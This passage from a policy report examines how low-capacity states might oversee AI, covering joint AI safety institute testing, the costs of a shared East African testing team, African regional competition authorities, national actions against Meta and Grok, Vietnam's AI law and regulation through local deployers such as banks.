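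In February 2026 South Africa's regulator, SAHPRA (2026), published a procedure for relying on ZaZiBoNa's assessments. It had already cleared an inherited backlog of 16,000 applications, partly by relying on reviews from regulators it trusted (Danks, Semete-Makokotlela and colleagues, 2025, *The Economic Impact of Reliance on an African Medicines Regulatory Authority*). A southern African scheme for veterinary medicines copied ZaZiBoNa's method but stalled for lack of assessors and money for meetings, though it has since resumed (*Veterinary medicinal product regulation in sub-Saharan Africa*).

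### What AI testing could copy

Joint review works best when every country reads the same file. Providers of advanced models already write safety reports and technical documents, so a region could ask for one package in a fixed format. But the package would go out of date quickly, because a provider may update its model several times a year, whereas a medicine's formula rarely changes. A review that took 259 days, the East African median for 2023, would often describe a version no longer in use.

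Reviewers also need to agree on what counts as a pass. About 95% of ZaZiBoNa's products were generics, and the main question about a generic is whether the body absorbs it in the same way as the original. Reviewers in different countries can check each other's answers to that question. East African agencies found it harder to review biological medicines, which are more complex, partly because they lacked the right experts. AI testing is more like reviewing biological medicines, since nobody has settled how often a chatbot may give dangerous advice before a regulator should act.

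Regulators can fund this work more easily when companies need something from them. Operators fund ECTEL because they need radio frequencies, and East African agencies can charge up to $2,000 for an application because companies need approval. The East African scheme charges no fee for the joint review, which helps explain why it still depended on donors. No AI provider has to apply to Uganda's government, so fees for AI testing would have to come from companies that do need a local licence, such as banks and telecoms operators.

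National regulators also have to trust the result enough to use it. Working together helped build that trust, because agencies exchanged staff and saw how their colleagues reviewed files. But even the stronger East African agencies sometimes refused to rely on one another, and the weaker ones often preferred to build their own skills. For AI, governments could agree in advance that a joint test report counts in each country unless the national regulator objects within, say, 30 days. A regulator could still disagree, but it could no longer delay a decision by doing nothing.

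### Joint tests of AI models so far

Governments have already tested AI models together. In November 2024 ten members, including Britain, the United States, Singapore, Kenya and the European Union, launched an international network of AI safety institutes. For the network's first exercise, American, British and Singaporean specialists tested Llama 3.1 405B, a large model that Meta had released for download. They measured its general knowledge, ability to answer from a given text without inventing facts, and performance in several languages. They found that small differences in how each team set up a test could change the score.

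Singapore led the next exercise, with Kenya, Japan, South Korea, Australia, Canada, France, Britain and the EU. The teams tested two downloadable models in ten languages, including Kiswahili, Malay and Telugu. They translated more than 6,000 prompts on subjects such as privacy, violent crime and copyright, and also tried to get past the models' safeguards. An AI model and people who spoke the languages both graded the answers.

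The models' safeguards varied by language and kind of harm, and tended to be somewhat weaker outside English. The AI grader's reliability also varied by language, so human graders were still necessary. This result is useful for low-capacity states such as Kenya, which could take part without a large laboratory by contributing people who spoke Kiswahili and understood local uses. Few other participants could easily have replaced them.

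A third exercise in 2025 tested AI agents, which carry out tasks such as sending messages or running code. Singapore led the tests on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, while Britain led those on cyberattacks. The participants focused on how to design such tests, so the results are weak evidence of which models are safe.

Singapore also ran a regional exercise in late 2024. People from nine Asian countries tried to make four models give culturally biased answers, in English and in their own languages. About seven in ten of the successful attempts were in regional languages. That share depends partly on how many attempts people made in each language, but it suggests that testing only in English misses a lot of cultural bias.

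These exercises show that countries with very different resources can share a test. No national regulator had to act on the results, so it is unclear whether any would. Because most of the work used models that anyone could download, the testers also needed little from the providers.

### What a regional testing centre would do

A regional centre could start by testing models that the public can already use. It could download open models and buy commercial access to the others, while one or two negotiators asked providers for more, such as early versions of models or the results of the providers' own safety tests. The ASEAN AI Safety Network could do this once it has staff, and so could the centre of excellence that East African ministers have called for.

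Testing in regional languages should come first, because the large institutes abroad have little reason to do it. A centre in East Africa could ask a chatbot the same questions in English, Kiswahili, Kinyarwanda, Luganda and Somali. It could check, for example, whether the chatbot gives a safe dose of a common medicine, or helps someone write a convincing message to steal mobile money. Two speakers of each language would grade the answers separately, and a third would settle disagreements. Automated prompts take hours to run, so the centre could repeat the tests whenever a provider changed its model.

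The centre could also compare the reports of AI failures that national regulators receive. If customer service systems at banks in Kampala and Kigali both revealed account details, the centre could see that the fault probably lay in a shared model or product, and warn the other countries. Each national regulator would still decide whether to order its banks to stop using the system.

### What a small shared team would cost

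The estimate below is for the eight members of the East African Community, and all its figures are assumptions. Testers cost $90,000 each a year, which is less than half the top salary at Britain's institute but high for the region's public services. Lawyers, managers and staff who handle incident reports cost $60,000 each, and work in each language costs $20,000. A shared team would also need a contact officer in every country, at $30,000 each, to act on its reports.

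| Yearly cost | One shared team | One national team |
|---|---|---|
| Testers | 8 × $90,000 = $720,000 | 4 × $90,000 = $360,000 |
| Other staff | 4 × $60,000 = $240,000 | 2 × $60,000 = $120,000 |
| Model access and computing | $400,000 | $200,000 |
| Language work | 10 × $20,000 = $200,000 | 2 × $20,000 = $40,000 |
| Premises, security and travel | $240,000 | $80,000 |
| Contact officers | 8 × $30,000 = $240,000 | None |
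| Total for the team | $2.04 million | $0.8 million |
| Total for eight states | $2.04 million | $6.4 million |

The shared team would cost about 32% as much as eight national ones. It would also need eight testers instead of 32, which probably matters more because the region may not have 32 qualified people who would accept the pay. Doubling the testers' pay would hardly change the ratio. If each country had only two testers, one other employee and less computing, a national team might cost $420,000. Eight of them would cost $3.36 million, still much more than the shared team.

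The shared team would cost more than separate national teams if only two countries took part ($1.86 million against $1.6 million), but less if three did ($1.89 million against $2.4 million). Kenya, Tanzania and Uganda could therefore start without the others and still save money.

If eight states split the bill equally, each would pay $255,000. That is about twelve times the yearly budget line of Uganda's data protection office and half of what South Sudan paid the Community in 2024–25, so an equal split would probably fail. If 200 licensed banks, insurers and telecoms operators paid instead, as operators do in the Caribbean, each would owe about $10,000 a year.

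A team of this size could test how a chatbot behaves in Kiswahili and investigate an AI failure at a bank. Unlike the British and American institutes, it could not test whether a new model would help someone make a biological weapon, because that takes rare expertise and secure facilities.

### Access, staff and host countries

A drug company that refuses to hand over its file cannot legally sell the medicine, but a model provider usually loses nothing by refusing to cooperate. A regional centre could still test the public version of a model, though the provider's terms of use may restrict attempts to break the model's safeguards, and the provider could close the centre's account. Public access also would not let the centre test a model before release.

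The centre might do better to ask for other institutes' test reports than for special access to the model. Medicines regulators regularly rely on other bodies' reviews. Uganda took an average of 54 to 65 days to approve medicines that the WHO had already checked, and 237 to 284 days for generics that Uganda reviewed in full itself, though some of the difference may come from the products themselves. Sharing the reports requires the company's consent, and AI institutes publish only some of their results, but a provider may find it easier to share a finished report than to open its model to another team.

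Trained staff will leave, whatever the centre pays. Burundi's medicines agency trained four pharmacists for joint reviews, and all four moved to other jobs. A shared team copes better with such losses. Suppose each tester had a one in four chance of leaving each year, independently of the others. A country with two testers would lose both in one year out of 16, and if eight countries had two testers each, at least one country would lose both in about 40% of years. A shared team of eight would lose two people a year on average, and the other six could train their replacements. The team would still recruit from the same small group as national regulators, so member countries might prefer to lend it staff for two years at a time and take them back with new skills.

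The country that hosts the centre may gain too much influence. By Ngum and colleagues' count, Tanzania and Uganda supplied 39 of the 62 reviewers in East Africa's joint medicines procedure. One of the seven agencies named unequal workloads as a problem, because the better-resourced agencies take the new and complex files while the others handle companies' replies. *Comparison of Three Regional Medicines Regulatory Harmonisation Initiatives in Africa* (Sithole, Ngum and colleagues, 2024) describes two ways of spreading the work. East Africa gave each of four countries a function to lead, with Rwanda in charge of information systems. West Africa moves the lead role to another country every two years.

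An AI centre could not easily move its computers and staff every two years, but it could rotate its leadership. The host could also accept limits, such as supplying no more than a third of the testers and having no power to approve reports alone. Kenya would be the obvious host in East Africa, since its data protection office is better funded than its neighbours' and it already takes part in the international tests. Burundi or South Sudan might resent that, but their realistic alternative is to have no testers.

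## Regional competition authorities: direct power over companies

Regional competition authorities in Africa have more power over companies than a regional AI testing centre would, because a model provider could refuse the centre's requests for documents without penalty. The Common Market for Eastern and Southern Africa (COMESA), a bloc of 21 states from Tunisia to Eswatini, has an authority in Lilongwe, Malawi, that can investigate companies, give them orders and fine them without waiting for a national regulator. It has used this power, known as supranational enforcement, since 2013. The East African Community and the Economic Community of West African States (ECOWAS) have since opened similar authorities. All three authorities deal mostly with routine mergers, and none appears to have won a contested case against a large technology company yet.

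### The legal basis

COMESA's treaty lets its Council of Ministers adopt regulations that bind every member state, including on competition. The Council adopted its first competition regulations in 2004 and replaced them on 4 December 2025. The new regulations (COMESA, 2025) bind companies as well as governments and took effect on approval, so no parliament had to ratify them. COMESA created a body to apply its competition rules, whereas ECOWAS left national regulators to apply its roaming regulation, which has similar force on paper.

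The regulations cover business conduct that affects at least two member states, even if the company is based elsewhere, and they take precedence over national competition law in these cases. The authority's board has nine commissioners, with no more than one from any country. Three of them decide each case, and no government can veto a decision against a company.

COMESA's competition authority can demand documents, summon witnesses and search premises, although a national authority must request any warrant needed. It can order a company to stop a practice or compensate customers, and fine the company up to 10% of its annual turnover in the region. A company that pays late owes another 2% of the fine for each day. Companies have 45 days to appeal to the COMESA Court of Justice, and the decision stands in the meantime unless the court suspends it.

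### Mergers, fees and staff

Most of the authority's cases are merger reviews. The companion COMESA (2025) rules require companies to notify the authority of a merger if together they have at least $60 million of turnover or assets in the region and at least two of them have $10 million each. Mergers that mainly concern one country are exempt. Companies cannot complete a notifiable merger until the authority approves it, normally within 120 days.

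Merging companies pay a fee of 0.1% of their combined turnover or assets in the region, up to $300,000. The authority keeps half and divides the rest among the affected countries in proportion to the companies' turnover in each. A government that demands its own filing for the same merger loses its share. National regulators therefore have a financial reason to leave cases to the regional authority. No regional text on data protection includes a similar incentive.

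The COMESA Competition Commission received 56 merger notifications in 2024 and told the companies in five of them that they did not need to file, according to its *Annual Report 2024* (2024). Fees then ranged from $50,000 to $200,000, according to Zawya's *Kenya, Zambia most affected by corporate mergers in Comesa*. If the other 51 all paid, the commission's half of the fees came to between $1.3 million and $5.1 million. A shared AI testing team for East Africa would cost about $2 million a year, so fees on this scale could pay for one. The commission also receives grants and is entitled to contributions from member states.

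Its technical staff are lawyers and economists, organised into divisions for competition, consumer protection, legal services and research. They could assess a merger between AI companies but would need new colleagues to test an AI model. They also help weaker national authorities. In 2024 they advised Eswatini, Egypt and Djibouti on their laws and trained officials from Comoros, DR Congo and Libya, among others.

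### Decided cases

The authority decided 43 mergers in 2024 and cleared them all without conditions. In 2023, it cleared 23, imposed conditions on three and prohibited one. Efficacy News reported that its chief executive, Willard Mwemba, has described a tougher record since 2013, including the end of several multi-billion-dollar mergers.

The authority can clear a plan that initially concerned it. The telecoms groups Airtel and Orange planned a joint company to connect an undersea internet cable to DR Congo. The authority worried that they would deny rival mobile operators access to the cable, and cleared the plan after the two groups confirmed that access would be open and fair.

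When the French broadcaster Canal+ bought MC Vision, a Mauritian pay-television company, Mauritius asked to review the effects on its own market. The regional authority agreed and approved the rest of the deal. Under the 2025 regulations, a member state has 28 days to make such a request, and the authority decides whether to grant it.

The COMESA Competition Commission's fines have been small. In 2021 it fined Helios Towers and the companies it had bought in Madagascar and Malawi about $102,000, or 0.05% of their turnover in the region, for failing to notify the merger in time. In 2023 it fined the Confederation of African Football and the Qatari broadcaster beIN $300,000 each over an exclusive television deal. Zambia Airways faced a fine of 2% of turnover in a consumer case, according to 256 Business News' *COMESA Competition Commission tightens oversight on mergers and consumer protection*.

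Investigations of company conduct also move slowly. In 2024 the authority continued seven investigations of restrictive practices, opened two and closed one. Such cases resemble AI enforcement more than merger reviews do, because the company has no deal waiting for approval and benefits from delay.

### Digital markets and the Meta inquiry

Under the 2025 rules, companies in digital markets must notify the authority of any merger worth at least $250 million if one of them operates in two or more member states. The authority looks at the deal's global value, according to Clyde & Co's *A New Era for Regional Merger Control* (2026). This matters for AI because a start-up can be worth billions of dollars while earning almost nothing in Zambia.

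The regulations also restrict "gatekeepers", meaning digital platforms that businesses depend on to reach customers. A designated gatekeeper may not favour its own products, use its business customers' data to compete with them, or combine personal data from its different services. The definition sets no numerical thresholds, so a company cannot easily tell in advance whether it qualifies.

The consumer chapter could apply to AI products more directly. Its definition of "product" includes services, so it probably covers chatbots. The authority can ban a harmful product from the whole region, at first for 90 days and then permanently, and it can adopt an international safety standard by notice. A one-sentence provision also forbids digital content that may harm consumers, but its brevity would give a provider good grounds to contest a broad reading in court. Still, none of the AI texts in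 the five blocs lets a regional body order an AI product off the market.

The authority's first prominent AI case is a competition investigation into Meta. The authority announced it on 17 February 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *COMESA Competition and Consumer Commission announced investigation into Meta Platforms*. In October 2025, Meta had changed its terms to stop providers of general-purpose AI from using the WhatsApp tool that businesses use to message customers, while building its own assistant into WhatsApp. AdLegal, a Ugandan advocacy group, complained to the authority, according to Natoolo's *COMESA Watchdog Intensifies Probe Into Meta*. Meta says the change was necessary to protect the platform's integrity, according to Mwanaspoti's *Comesa’s Meta probe raises local AI bots control stakes*.

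The European Commission opened a case on the same conduct in December 2025. On 9 June 2026 it ordered Meta to give rival AI providers access to WhatsApp until the investigation ends (Law Society of Ireland's *Meta’s AI rivals must have WhatsApp access*). The order can last up to three years, and the Commission rejected Meta's argument that technical pressures justified its ban (MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*). COMESA's authority can also issue interim orders but does not appear to have issued one against Meta in almost ten months. It could save work by using the Commission's published reasoning, but it would have to establish for itself that Meta dominates the COMESA market.

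### The East African and West African authorities

| Authority | First adopted rules | Began work | Members | Main overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMESA | 2004 | 2013 | 21 | East African Community (six shared members) |
| East African Community | 2006 | Merger filings from November 2025 | 8 | COMESA (six shared members) |
| ECOWAS | 2008 | October 2024 | 12 | UEMOA, the West African monetary union (five shared members) |

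Each bloc took nine to 19 years to turn its first competition rules into a working authority. Blocs could avoid most of that delay with an AI rule if an existing authority applied it.

The East African authority has taken merger notifications since 1 November 2025, and companies must wait for its approval before completing a deal, according to Debevoise's *African Merger Control Update* (2025). It can also act against cartels and abuse of a dominant position. The regional Assembly strengthened the authority's powers in 2023, and regulations in 2025 set thresholds, fees and penalties (Spencer West's *East African Community Competition Authority Merger Control Regime to Commence 1 November* (2025)). National regulators kept the cases they had already begun.

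The East African Community's competition authority was supposed to save companies from filing in several countries, but Kenya, Uganda, Rwanda, Burundi, DR Congo and Somalia also belong to COMESA, so companies can still have to file with both blocs. Zawya's *EAC merger maze* gives the example of Vodacom's plan to raise its stake in the Kenyan telecoms company Safaricom from 35% to 55%. Vodacom had to notify both regional authorities, which added at least $100,000 in fees. The East African threshold is also lower than COMESA's, at $35 million of combined turnover or assets.

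The two authorities signed a cooperation agreement in June 2025. The East African registrar, Stellah Onyancha, acknowledged the double filing and said the authorities were working towards an amendment that would let them refer cases to whichever was better placed to handle them. Until governments adopt such an amendment, only mergers outside COMESA's jurisdiction will have a single regional filing.

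The ECOWAS authority, based in Gambia, started work on 1 October 2024. Companies that operate in at least two member states must notify it of mergers above a revenue threshold, and it can fine those that don't. By spring 2025 it had received at least eight notifications and approved three, usually within two to three months, according to Bryce and Mia. The Standard's *Ecowas’s new competition authority to probe Gambia, others* (2024) reported that the authority had also studied digital markets and planned investigations. In June 2026 trade ministers approved a draft regulation on cross-border consumer protection and sent it to the Council of Ministers (ECOWAS, 2026).

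The ECOWAS competition authority's relationship with Nigeria is less settled. The Nigerian law firm Streamsowers & Köhn took the view in *Highlights of Merger Control Under the ECOWAS Competition Framework* (2024) that national laws do not apply to cross-border mergers. But two of the firm's lawyers, Hilary-Nwokonko and Izuogu (2025), warned in *Merger Control 2025* that companies might still have to file with both the regional and national authorities until the two agreed on how to coordinate. Nigeria is unlikely to hand over its most important cases quickly, and it pursued its competition case against Meta at the national level.

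### Why companies comply

Companies notify mergers mainly because they want legal certainty. If they complete a deal without approval, the authority can order them to undo it, which may cost far more than the filing fee. The numerical thresholds also help because a company's lawyers can check them against its accounts. A right of appeal makes it easier for governments and investors to accept a foreign panel's decision. An appeal does not suspend the decision, so a company cannot appeal simply to gain time.

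Collecting a fine from an unwilling company is harder. The authority can sue for the money in the COMESA Court, whose decisions member states must enforce, but a national court would probably still have to seize the company's assets. Helios owned towers in Madagascar and Malawi, but an AI provider may have only customers there, and their payments may go straight to an account abroad.

COMESA's maximum fine is also much smaller than the EU's. If a provider earned $20 million a year in the region, COMESA could fine it at most $2 million, while the EU's ceiling is never below €15 million.

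### A notification duty for AI providers

A bloc could require AI providers to notify it once they pass a certain number of users. A user threshold would suit AI better than a turnover threshold, because many people in poorer countries use free versions. Companies already report their number of active users, where relevant, under COMESA's merger rules. The EU applies its strictest online platform rules at 45 million monthly users, about a tenth of its population. COMESA has more than 600 million people but fewer internet users than the EU, so it might start at five million users across at least two countries.

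A provider above the threshold would name a legal representative in the region, list its products, submit its latest safety test results and report serious failures within a few days. The authority could then pass the reports to national regulators. It would not need to approve each model, which would delay updates and require staff it does not have.

If each provider paid COMESA's maximum merger fee of $300,000, seven providers would cover a $2 million testing team. If the authority gave half the money to member states, as it does with merger fees, it would need 14 providers. Fewer than 14 would probably pass the threshold, so the bloc would have to choose between funding the team and rewarding governments for their cooperation.

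The duty to notify would lack the main sanction of merger control, since the provider has no deal at stake. The bloc could instead bar banks, insurers and telecoms operators, which need local licences, from buying from a provider that had failed to notify. Banning the provider's product would be a last resort, partly because it would also hurt its users.

A user threshold would also miss some of the most dangerous systems. A model that is very good at hacking might have only a few thousand users, and a company that publishes a model for download cannot count the people who run it. Notification would work best for widely used assistants, where the main risks are bad advice, fraud and leaks of personal data.

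Competition and consumer protection law may not support a general duty on AI safety, so COMESA's ministers would probably need to adopt a new regulation. Their recent overhaul of the competition rules took more than a year. An AI provider might also challenge the legal basis in court.

The authority could begin sooner with a market inquiry, which the 2025 regulations already allow. It could ask the largest AI providers how many users they have in each country, which safety tests they run in local languages and what complaints they receive. Companies must answer, and the authority can fine them for late, incomplete or misleading replies.

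## National action against AI and platform companies

National regulators have achieved more against large technology companies than any regional authority has. Nigeria won a $220 million case against Meta before a tribunal. Brazil stopped Meta from training AI on its users' posts until it changed how it treated them. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked a chatbot until its owner promised safeguards, and Vietnam now has an AI law that applies to foreign providers. All five governments acted without waiting for their regional blocs. However, some of these victories were later much reduced, and these countries are all much bigger or richer than the states that most need help.

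### Nigeria's cases against Meta

Nigeria's Federal Competition and Consumer Protection Commission (FCCPC) and the country's data protection authority jointly investigated Meta's WhatsApp. FCCPC (2025) dates the start to 2020, while *Nigerian Meta decision* (2024), an analysis by the free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19, gives May 2021, after WhatsApp updated its privacy policy. The FCCPC also reports that the investigation lasted 38 months, which fits the later date better. Meta offered remedies in April 2024, but the FCCPC considered them inadequate.

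On 19 July 2024 Nigeria's FCCPC fined Meta and WhatsApp $220 million. *Client Alert ARCON Suit and FCCPC Order* (2024), a note by the Nigerian law firm Templars, traces the penalty to regulations the government issued in 2020 under its competition and consumer protection act. The FCCPC found that the companies had transferred Nigerians' data without authorisation, treated Nigerian users worse than others and tied WhatsApp to other Meta services. According to the law firm Michalsons, it also ordered them to return to their 2016 data-sharing practices. The fine equalled about half a day of Meta's 2024 revenue, so the data orders probably worried the company more.

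Meta appealed in August 2024. The Competition and Consumer Protection Tribunal dismissed the appeal on 25 April 2025, but set aside one of the FCCPC's orders for lack of a legal basis. The tribunal gave the companies 60 days to pay the $220 million fine, according to Nairametrics' *Tribunal orders Meta, WhatsApp to pay FCCPC $220 million fine* (2025). It also awarded the regulator $35,000 for its investigation, which is unlikely to have covered the cost of 38 months of work. The tribunal held that a consumer regulator could act on privacy even though Nigeria has a separate data protection authority. A country without a privacy regulator might also be able to use its consumer law to protect privacy.

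By then Meta faced three Nigerian fines totalling more than $290 million, including one from the advertising regulator, according to *Why Meta is in trouble in Nigeria*. Semafor reported in *Nigeria accuses Meta of pressure campaign over threat to cut off apps* (2025) that the company had warned it "may be forced to effectively shut down the Facebook and Instagram services" there. Meta did not mention WhatsApp, the service at the centre of the case, which had an estimated 51 million Nigerian users.

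The FCCPC replied that leaving would not cancel Meta's liabilities. According to Riliwan (2025), in *Meta $220M Fine in Nigeria*, it also complained that Meta had accepted much larger penalties in Texas and the European Union without threatening to leave. The complaint was not quite fair, because Meta had warned investors in 2022 that it might have to withdraw Facebook and Instagram from Europe over limits on data transfers. Meta stayed in both Nigeria and Europe.

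However, Meta does not appear to have paid the $220 million. In September 2026, more than a year after the deadline, it was still negotiating an out-of-court settlement, according to Africa Intelligence's *Meta seeks settlement with Abuja following $220m fine* (2026).

The Nigeria Data Protection Commission gave up much more. It began investigating Meta in September 2023 and on 18 February 2025 ordered the company to pay $32.8 million, obtain users' express consent before using their data for adverts based on their online behaviour, and stop sending their data abroad without approval. Meta sued, and the judge refused to suspend the orders while the case was pending. A ruling was due on 3 October 2025, but that day the two sides announced they would settle.

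The Nigerian newspaper Premium Times obtained the settlement and compared it with the original orders in *Inside Nigeria's Deal to Write Off $32.8 Million Fine Against Meta* (2026), carried by allAfrica. The data commission dropped the fine and every order. Meta admitted nothing. It agreed to pay the commission's lawyers and promised to use its "best endeavours" to improve its safeguards under a law that already bound it. The commission can act on future breaches but cannot reopen the matters in the case.

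The commission's spokesperson, Itunu Dosekun, defended the settlement as a way to correct breaches without harming business. In June 2026 the commission launched a two-year programme of training, research and public awareness with Meta's support, and described it as part of the settlement, according to allAfrica's *NDPC, Meta Launch 2-Year Data Protection Initiative After Regulatory Settlement* (2026). Premium Times's account of the terms does not mention such a programme. The money may be useful, but it gives the regulator a reason to stay on good terms with a company it supervises.

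Private claimants then won part of what the commission had given up. A rights group and five individuals sued Meta in January 2026. On 25 September the High Court of Lagos State held that Meta had violated their constitutional right to privacy, and Nigeria's data protection act, by profiling them for advertising. Rijo (2026), in *Meta loses Nigerian privacy suit over behavioural ads, must pay $100,000*, reports that the judge rejected Meta's argument that its terms of service made the profiling a contractual necessity. The court also gave Meta eight weeks to show that its Nigerian operations comply with the act. The claimants received $100,000 of the $200 million they had asked for, and Meta can appeal, but they obtained a clear finding against the company in about eight months.

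### Brazil's suspension of AI training

Meta changed its privacy policy so that, from 26 June 2024, it could train AI on Brazilians' public posts on its platforms. On 2 July Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, ordered Meta to stop and set a fine of 50,000 reais (about $9,000) for each day it did not comply, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued preventive measures in ANPD investigation into Meta's privacy policy*. The order was a preventive measure, which the authority can impose while it investigates.

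Future of Privacy Forum's *Processing of Personal Data for AI Training in Brazil* describes the Brazilian authority's legal reasoning. Meta relied on "legitimate interests", a ground that lets a company use personal data without consent if it respects people's rights and reasonable expectations. The authority considered this ground inadequate because public posts can reveal someone's religion, politics or sexuality, and Brazilian law sets stricter conditions for using such data. It also doubted that people who had shared photos with friends years earlier could have expected a company to train AI on those photos.

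The other, simpler objections were that Meta had told European users about the change by email and in its apps, while Brazilians had to find it in the company's online privacy centre, and that Brazilians had to go through eight steps to reach the opt-out form. Meta had also not explained how the training served children's interests, as Brazilian law requires.

The authority's staff read a policy, compared how Meta treated two groups of users and counted the steps in a menu, without needing to examine Meta's AI model. Much smaller regulators could make the same checks, and a company will find it awkward to refuse people in one country what it already gives Europeans.

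Meta asked the authority to reconsider. It also paused its AI assistant in Brazil, according to the website TRPlane. On 10 July the authority upheld the order, because Meta had described remedies without giving dates or evidence that they were in place. It gave the company five more working days to certify that it had stopped the training.

The authority lifted the suspension on 30 August after Meta presented a compliance plan. The company agreed to notify users at least 30 days before the training began, simplify the opt-out and open it to people without an account, and disguise identities in the data. It also agreed not to use data from anyone under 18. Brazilian users started receiving the notices on 3 September, according to Reuters' *Following data protection authority's demand, Meta will inform users* (2024).

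The daily fine was too small to explain why Meta cooperated. Ignoring the order for all 59 days would have cost it about 3 million reais, or roughly half a million dollars. Meta was probably more worried about the larger penalties in the data protection law and a long conflict in a country with 102 million active Facebook users.

Meta still got most of what it wanted, since it could train on adults' posts unless they objected. The authority postponed ruling on whether legitimate interests were a sufficient legal ground, and did not decide what should happen to data Meta had used before July. But I find this the most convincing of the national cases, because Meta changed its practices across a whole country within two months.

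### Indonesia, Malaysia and Grok

Around the start of 2026, people on X used Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to produce sexualised images of real women and children. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January and Malaysia blocked it the next day. They were the first countries to do so, according to *Malaysia, Indonesia block Grok AI bot over explicit images* (Berry, 2026). The Philippines announced a ban on 15 January and treated the chatbot's "undressing" of people as a cybercrime, according to RSIS (2026), a Singaporean research institute.

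Indonesia's digital ministry appears to have relied on a 2020 regulation that requires online services to keep prohibited content off their systems. The Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission (MCMC) could use a communications law that makes it an offence to send obscene material online, and it hired lawyers to start proceedings against X and xAI.

A government can block a website without the foreign company's agreement by ordering the internet providers it licenses to stop connecting users to the site. In this case, a government did not need to test the model either, because anyone could see the images on X. Blocking is crude because users can get around it with a VPN, and because it also cuts off people who use the chatbot for homework or translation.

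X announced in mid-January that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing. The Southeast Asian blocks were probably only part of the reason, since European regulators had also opened inquiries. Malaysia restored access after nearly two weeks. Indonesia restored it on 1 February, according to The Jakarta Post's *Indonesia lets Grok resume, lifting ban over sexualised images* (2026). ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026) had already listed Indonesia among the countries that restored access in late January, but 1 February is probably right because that date comes with a ministry statement.

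In that statement, which APSN (2026) reproduced, the Indonesian official Alexander Sabar said that X had sent a written commitment with concrete steps to prevent abuse. He called the commitment the basis for evaluation, "not the end of the supervision process". According to the trade publication Marketing-Interactive, the steps included procedures for responding to incidents, and the ministry threatened to block Grok again if it found violations. Public accounts contain few technical details, so it is hard to know whether xAI did anything for Indonesia and Malaysia beyond the restrictions it had announced for everyone.

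The ministry also promised to verify the measures continuously. This is harder than imposing a block, because someone has to try to make Grok produce the forbidden images, in Indonesian as well as English, each time xAI updates it.

The three governments acted within six days of one another, without a decision by ASEAN. The timing probably made their blocks more effective, because xAI lost access to about 440 million people.

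### Vietnam's AI law

Vietnam's National Assembly passed an AI law on 10 December 2025, and it took effect on 1 March 2026. The law borrows many of its concepts from the EU's AI Act, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *New Law on Artificial Intelligence Takes Effect on 1 March 2026*.

The National Assembly of Vietnam's *Law on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) has three risk classes, and providers classify their own systems.

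| Class | Definition | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| High | The system could significantly damage life, health, rights, or national or public interests | Assessment before use, risk management, technical records, human supervision, incident reports |
| Medium | The system could confuse or manipulate people who do not realise they are dealing with AI | Telling users that they are dealing with AI, labelling its output, explaining the system to inspectors |
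| Low | Everything else | Explanations to the authorities if there are signs of a violation |

Providers must notify the Ministry of Science and Technology of how they have classified a medium-risk or high-risk system before they launch it. This saves the ministry work, because companies prepare the files and officials can concentrate on the doubtful ones, but the ministry still needs people who can recognise a false classification. The prime minister lists the high-risk systems that an independent body must certify before anyone uses them. Providers can assess other high-risk systems themselves.

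Foreign providers of high-risk systems must have a legal contact point in Vietnam. If the system needs certification, they must have a commercial presence or an authorised representative there. The ministry can send questions to a contact point, but a contact point alone gives it no assets to seize if the company ignores them. When a serious incident occurs, the ministry can request that the company suspend or recall the system.

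The law is ambiguous about what inspectors may see. A provider explaining a high-risk system does not have to reveal source code, detailed algorithms or "parameter sets", which presumably include a model's weights. Another article requires companies under inspection to hand over training data and technical files, subject to intellectual property law. ASEAN's digital agreement may also limit access to source code.

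Vietnam's law has a larger gap for advanced AI because, unlike the EU's act, it sets no separate duties for developers of general-purpose models. A public chatbot would probably count as medium-risk, unless the government listed it as high-risk. Its provider would have to tell users that they are talking to a machine, but would not have to test whether the model could help someone build a weapon.

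Systems already in use before March 2026 have 12 months to comply, or 18 months, until 1 September 2027, in health care, education and finance. The authorities can order a system to stop earlier if they find a risk of serious damage.

Two days before Vietnam's AI law took effect, the Computer and Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, asked the country for an 18-month moratorium. Kashyap (2026) reports in *If AI Rules Must Wait, Southeast Asia Should Set the Terms* that the law started on time anyway. The association had a reasonable complaint, because companies had less than 12 weeks between the vote and the start date, and new systems got no transition period. *Vietnam artificial intelligence law foundation and outlook* (2026), by the law firm Baker McKenzie, explains that the law also left many details to later decrees, including the rules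 on foreign providers' local presence. But the law already gave existing systems in the three most sensitive sectors the 18 months the industry wanted.

It is too early to judge the law by its results, since the first deadline for existing systems is in March 2027. But it shows that a middle-income country can write such a law and put it into force despite objections from some of the world's largest companies.

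### Regulating through local deployers

A government needs much less power over foreign firms if it regulates the local organisations that use their models. A bank, hospital or ministry has a building, staff and usually a licence, so it cannot ignore its regulator.

In 2024 the Monetary Authority of Singapore, which licenses and inspects the country's banks, reviewed how selected banks managed AI and published good practices for the whole industry. Under this guidance, a bank should know which AI systems it uses, test them before and after they go live, ask suppliers to report changes to their models, and keep records that inspectors can read. The guidance is not binding, and the authority cannot fine a bank merely for departing from it. But inspectors can take a bank's practice into account when they assess its risks, and a bank that does badly in that assessment can expect closer supervision.

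Kashyap recommends extending this approach to other sectors. Under this proposal, the deployer should obtain the supplier's own account of what the model is for, where it fails and which tests support this. Because suppliers mostly test in Europe or the United States, the deployer should also run its own tests on local customers and languages. Their contract should provide for advance notice of updates, a deadline for reporting incidents, cooperation with inspectors and a right to suspend use. If the supplier refuses, the deployer can test more, use the model for fewer tasks or not use it.

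The testing need not be expensive. A bank in Freetown that wants a chatbot to answer customers in Krio and English could write 500 typical questions, including some attempts to extract another customer's details, and have two employees grade each answer separately. If each employee spent two minutes per answer, grading would take about 33 hours of work in total. The bank could repeat this after each update, and Sierra Leone's central bank would only need to check the records.

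Many low-capacity states already have a bank supervisor, and some share one. UEMOA's Banking Commission supervises banks in eight countries, including Togo and Guinea-Bissau. If the Commission adopted AI guidance like Singapore's, banks in all eight would have to take it seriously, without any parliament needing to pass an AI law.

Vietnam places more of the liability on deployers. If a high-risk system causes damage even though everyone followed the rules, the deployer must compensate the victim, and can recover the money from the provider or developer only if they have agreed to that. Victims benefit because they can sue a hospital in Hanoi instead of a company in California. But a small hospital may be unable to get a large provider to agree, and would then pay for a fault it could neither see nor fix. It might reasonably decide not to use AI.

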